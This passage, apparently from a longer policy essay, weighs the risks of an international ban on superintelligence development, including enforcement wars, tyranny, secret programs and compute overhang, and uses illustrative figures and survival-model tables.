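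This is why the draft bans research. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress to 10 percent a year, the limit would take about 29 years to fall to a single chip. But progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold in one step, and another discovery like it could suddenly make the limit obsolete. The research ban also restricts what scientists may publish and teach, which Barnett points out people ordinarily consider free speech.

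A ban could plausibly work without a police state. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so governments could watch factories and data centers instead of private homes. International inspectors already monitor over 700 nuclear facilities without a world government, and the American regulator keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

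When a critic made a similar point about nuclear treaties, Belrose answered that she had allowed for an ordinary treaty but thought that stopping AI would very likely take something stronger. The history of nuclear weapons gives her some support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have all built nuclear weapons. The treaty can still be considered a success, but a ban on superintelligence could fail if even one country broke it. Nuclear inspections are good evidence that governments can monitor a technology without tyranny, but much weaker evidence that they can monitor one tightly enough to enforce such a ban.

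Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that people chose not to develop, thinks the world is more likely to muddle through than to become a dystopia. No American nuclear reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023. Someone who learned this in 1978 might have predicted a war, an economic collapse or a police state, but instead regulation stifled one industry while the rest of the economy kept growing.

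Heninger expects a ban on AI to have similarly undramatic results. Innovation in most industries is concentrated in a few cities, and when regulation breaks up one of these clusters, the work usually doesn't move to another country. Investors and talented people would go into other fields, so algorithms would improve much more slowly than they do now. He acknowledges that AI researchers can work remotely and that software is easy to copy.

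Most of Heninger's examples cover about 50 years, so they are useful evidence about a century-long halt but provide little evidence about a thousand-year one. He doubts a police state would be better at maintaining such a long halt. Any institution that lasts that long has to convince each new generation that it is worth keeping, and force is a poor way to do that.

Advanced AI could also help a tyrant more than a ban would. Past dictators needed many people to watch everyone else. By 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. AI could do much of this work, so a dictator would need the loyalty of far fewer people. MIRI's team grants that governments could abuse the powers in its draft. But it argues that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence might give unrivaled power to between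 one and ten people.

A ban would prevent that while it lasted, but governments would keep the tools they already have. Existing AI can recognize faces and search private messages, and governments could use it to enforce the ban. Barnett adds that the effects on a country's politics might outlast the ban, just as decades of communist rule still influence how people vote in eastern Germany.

### Could enforcement start a war?

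Under the MIRI draft, a country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the coalition could send inspectors or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the offender's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. Members could do the same to countries that had never joined. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large groups of chips and would remain a possible target.

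Governments have used force in this way before. In 2010 a cyberweapon called Stuxnet, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. In June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas a strike on data centers in China, Russia or the United States could start a nuclear war. The draft commits its members not to treat such strikes as provocative, but a government under attack might not keep that promise. Threats of force are therefore most credible against the countries least able to build superintelligence.

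The danger also depends on how much time governments have to settle a dispute. The draft allows chips to remain in use, so a country that broke the agreement could start a forbidden training run quickly, and its rivals might have to decide whether to strike before diplomacy could work. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. MIRI's team considered this but decided the extra time was not clearly worth the loss of today's AI. The team also mentions a compromise in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large groups of chips.

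Without a ban, an AI race could also start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that rivals may misjudge their strength because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might expect to win. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its computers. Some governments might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the paper cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating that decision.

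Rendall and colleagues also report some grounds for optimism. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and others expect spies to copy any breakthrough before it gives one country a lasting advantage.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much an AI race, or enforcing a ban, would raise the chance of a major war. Suppose, for illustration, that a race would raise it by two percentage points a year for ten years, while enforcing a ban would raise it by 0.3 points a year for as long as the ban lasted. The total added risk from the ban would match that from the race after about 67 years. If the race resumed when the ban ended, humanity would face both risks.

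Many conflicts over enforcement would be strikes on weaker countries, which would kill people but would be unlikely to threaten humanity's survival, so the existential risk comes mainly from a clash between nuclear powers. An agreement that the United States and China both wanted would probably carry less risk of such a clash than a race between them. An attempt by one to impose a ban on the other could easily be more dangerous than the race.

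### What if the ban leaks?

*Pause For Thought* points out that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause. A poorly enforced pause therefore holds back careful developers and lets the others catch up. MIRI's team estimates that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

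A secret program would probably take fewer precautions than a legal one. Its leaders could not invite outside experts to test their system, and the fear of discovery would give them a reason to hurry. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large project but could miss a few researchers trying an unusual approach on ordinary computers.

The draft makes detection harder by requiring both the United States and China to approve surprise inspections, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

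Whether a ban is worthwhile can depend on how likely a secret program is to build superintelligence first. Suppose superintelligence would carry a 20 percent step risk if a legal developer built it today, a halt would lower that risk to 5 percent, and a secret program would carry a 50 percent risk. Ignoring other hazards, the halt improves humanity's chances only if the probability that a secret program gets there first is below one in three. Over a 30-year halt, that means a yearly probability below about 1.3 percent. If the halt would lower the legal developer's risk only to 15 percent, the total probability of a secret program getting there first must be below about one in seven.

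A secret program would also be slower. If the research ban worked, the program's staff would have few new papers to read and no better chips to buy, and many of the best researchers would refuse to join. So even a ban that some people evaded might delay superintelligence by decades. But the delay would help much less if the people who built it ignored what safety researchers had learned. MIRI's team admits that world leaders might have to choose between letting a secret project succeed and abandoning the agreement so they can build superintelligence themselves.

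### Would progress jump when the ban ended?

An overhang could make the end of a halt dangerous even if nobody cheated. *Pause For Thought* explains that a sudden jump might be worse than steady progress, because gradual improvement lets people find and fix problems in fairly simple systems before they face much more powerful ones.

The size of the overhang depends on what the ban covers. The table shows how much more effective computation the same budget would buy at the end of a halt. It is based on the assumptions that chip prices halve every two and a half years unless the ban prevents this, and that algorithms improve by 10 percent a year if some research continues.

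| What improves during the halt | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither chips nor algorithms | No change | No change |
| Algorithms only | 2.6 times | 17 times |
| Chips only | 16 times | About 4,100 times |
| Both | About 41 times | About 71,000 times |

These numbers look less alarming when compared with progress without a halt. If chip prices kept falling at the same rate and algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the same budget would buy nearly a million times as much after ten years. A 41-fold overhang equals less than three years of that progress, and a 71,000-fold overhang equals about eight. So AI would still be far behind where it would have been without the halt, but several years of advances might arrive within months.

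If a ban covered only AI training, chipmakers could still improve their chips, though they would have less reason to without AI companies as customers. A moratorium on new data centers would limit the number of chips in use but not their quality. The MIRI draft forbids research on better chips but lets factories keep making existing designs. If factories made the same number of chips each year and each chip lasted six years, the number of working chips would level off at six years' production.

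Stopping hardware progress would hold back improvements in phones, medical equipment and the computers that run narrow AI, which governments might need against pandemics. It would also bring many more people under the treaty. MIRI's team estimates that the main hardware companies employ about a million people, though only a few thousand researchers may be crucial.

Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear example. The record for the tallest building fits his conclusion. The Empire State Building held it for about 40 years after 1931. Engineers got better materials and computers in that time, but the World Trade Center tower that broke the record was only about 10 percent taller. Industries also lose skills when they stop building. Heninger notes that countries constructing nuclear plants today still use designs from before 1970.

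AI might be an exception, because developers can add chips to a training run much faster than builders can put up a taller tower. They would still have to rebuild their teams and relearn how to run such large projects. Governments could soften the jump by raising the training limit in steps, but only if they ended the halt deliberately. If it collapsed because one country broke it, everyone would want to use the whole overhang at once.

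### Which dangers grow with time?

A halt of a few months would create little overhang and end before governments could build a worldwide surveillance system. In a longer halt, war may be most likely near the beginning, when governments are tracking down chips and pressuring countries that refuse to join, and again near the end if the agreement breaks down. As long as algorithms or chips keep improving, the overhang grows each year. Tyranny and secret development also become more likely, because inspectors have to watch more people and a secret program needs fewer resources. If a ban froze both algorithms and chips, these dangers would increase much more slowly, though officials would still have another chance each year to abuse their powers.

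The survival model can include these dangers as a further hazard during the wait. The table again assumes a 50 percent initial step risk, a 0.1 percent background hazard and safety progress of 5 percent a year. Permanent tyranny counts the same as extinction.

| Yearly existential risk from the ban itself | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 years | 92% |
| 0.1% throughout | 51 years | 87% |
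| 0.1% at first, doubling every 14 years | 31 years | 80% |

These rates are only illustrative, but they show how much a growing danger shortens the best halt. In the last case, a 31-year halt is far safer than an immediate launch. If governments extended it to 65 years, the chance of a good outcome would fall to about 56 percent, only slightly better than the 50 percent from an immediate launch.
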